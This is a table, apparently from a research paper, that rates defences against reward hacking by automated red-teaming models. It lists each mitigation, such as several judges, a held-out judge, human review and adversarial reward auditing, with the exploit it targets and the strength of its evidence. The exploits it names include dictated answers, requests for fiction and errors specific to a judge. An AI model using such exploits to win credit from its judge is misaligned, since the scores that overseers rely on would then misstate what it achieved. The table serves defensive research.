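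| Reference-model prior | Implausible prompts | Weak; doesn't address errors in the judge |
| Novelty and entropy bonuses | Variants of one successful prompt | Weak; can reward new wordings of the same exploit |
| Frank-Wolfe penalty | Strategies that earlier investigators used | Moderate for variety, from a comparison with DPO; mixed for dictation |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Copies of one successful prompt | Weak; present but not tested separately |
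| Prompt judge | Dictated answers and requests for fiction | Weak; targets the exploit directly but lacks a test by removal |
| Goal check | Prompts that drift from the goal | Weak; tested only by removing a whole training stage |
| Dropping invalid attempts | Credit or blame for technical failures | No training test, but sound in principle |
| Required-content check | Leaving out the hard part of the task | Good for the accuracy of the best checkers; effect on training unmeasured |
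| Off-target veto | Credit for an unrelated failure | Weak; depends on the judge that makes the error |
| Several targets | Tricks specific to one model | Weak; no direct test |
| Several judges | Errors specific to one judge | Moderate in chat models, where it gave partial protection; untested in investigators |
| Held-out judge | Errors specific to the training judge | Good for detection, except for errors that judges share |
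| Human review | False successes of any kind | Good for detection; prevention depends on repairing the judge |
| Adversarial reward auditing | Errors visible in the judge's activations | Strong in chat models, including tests by removal; untested in investigators |
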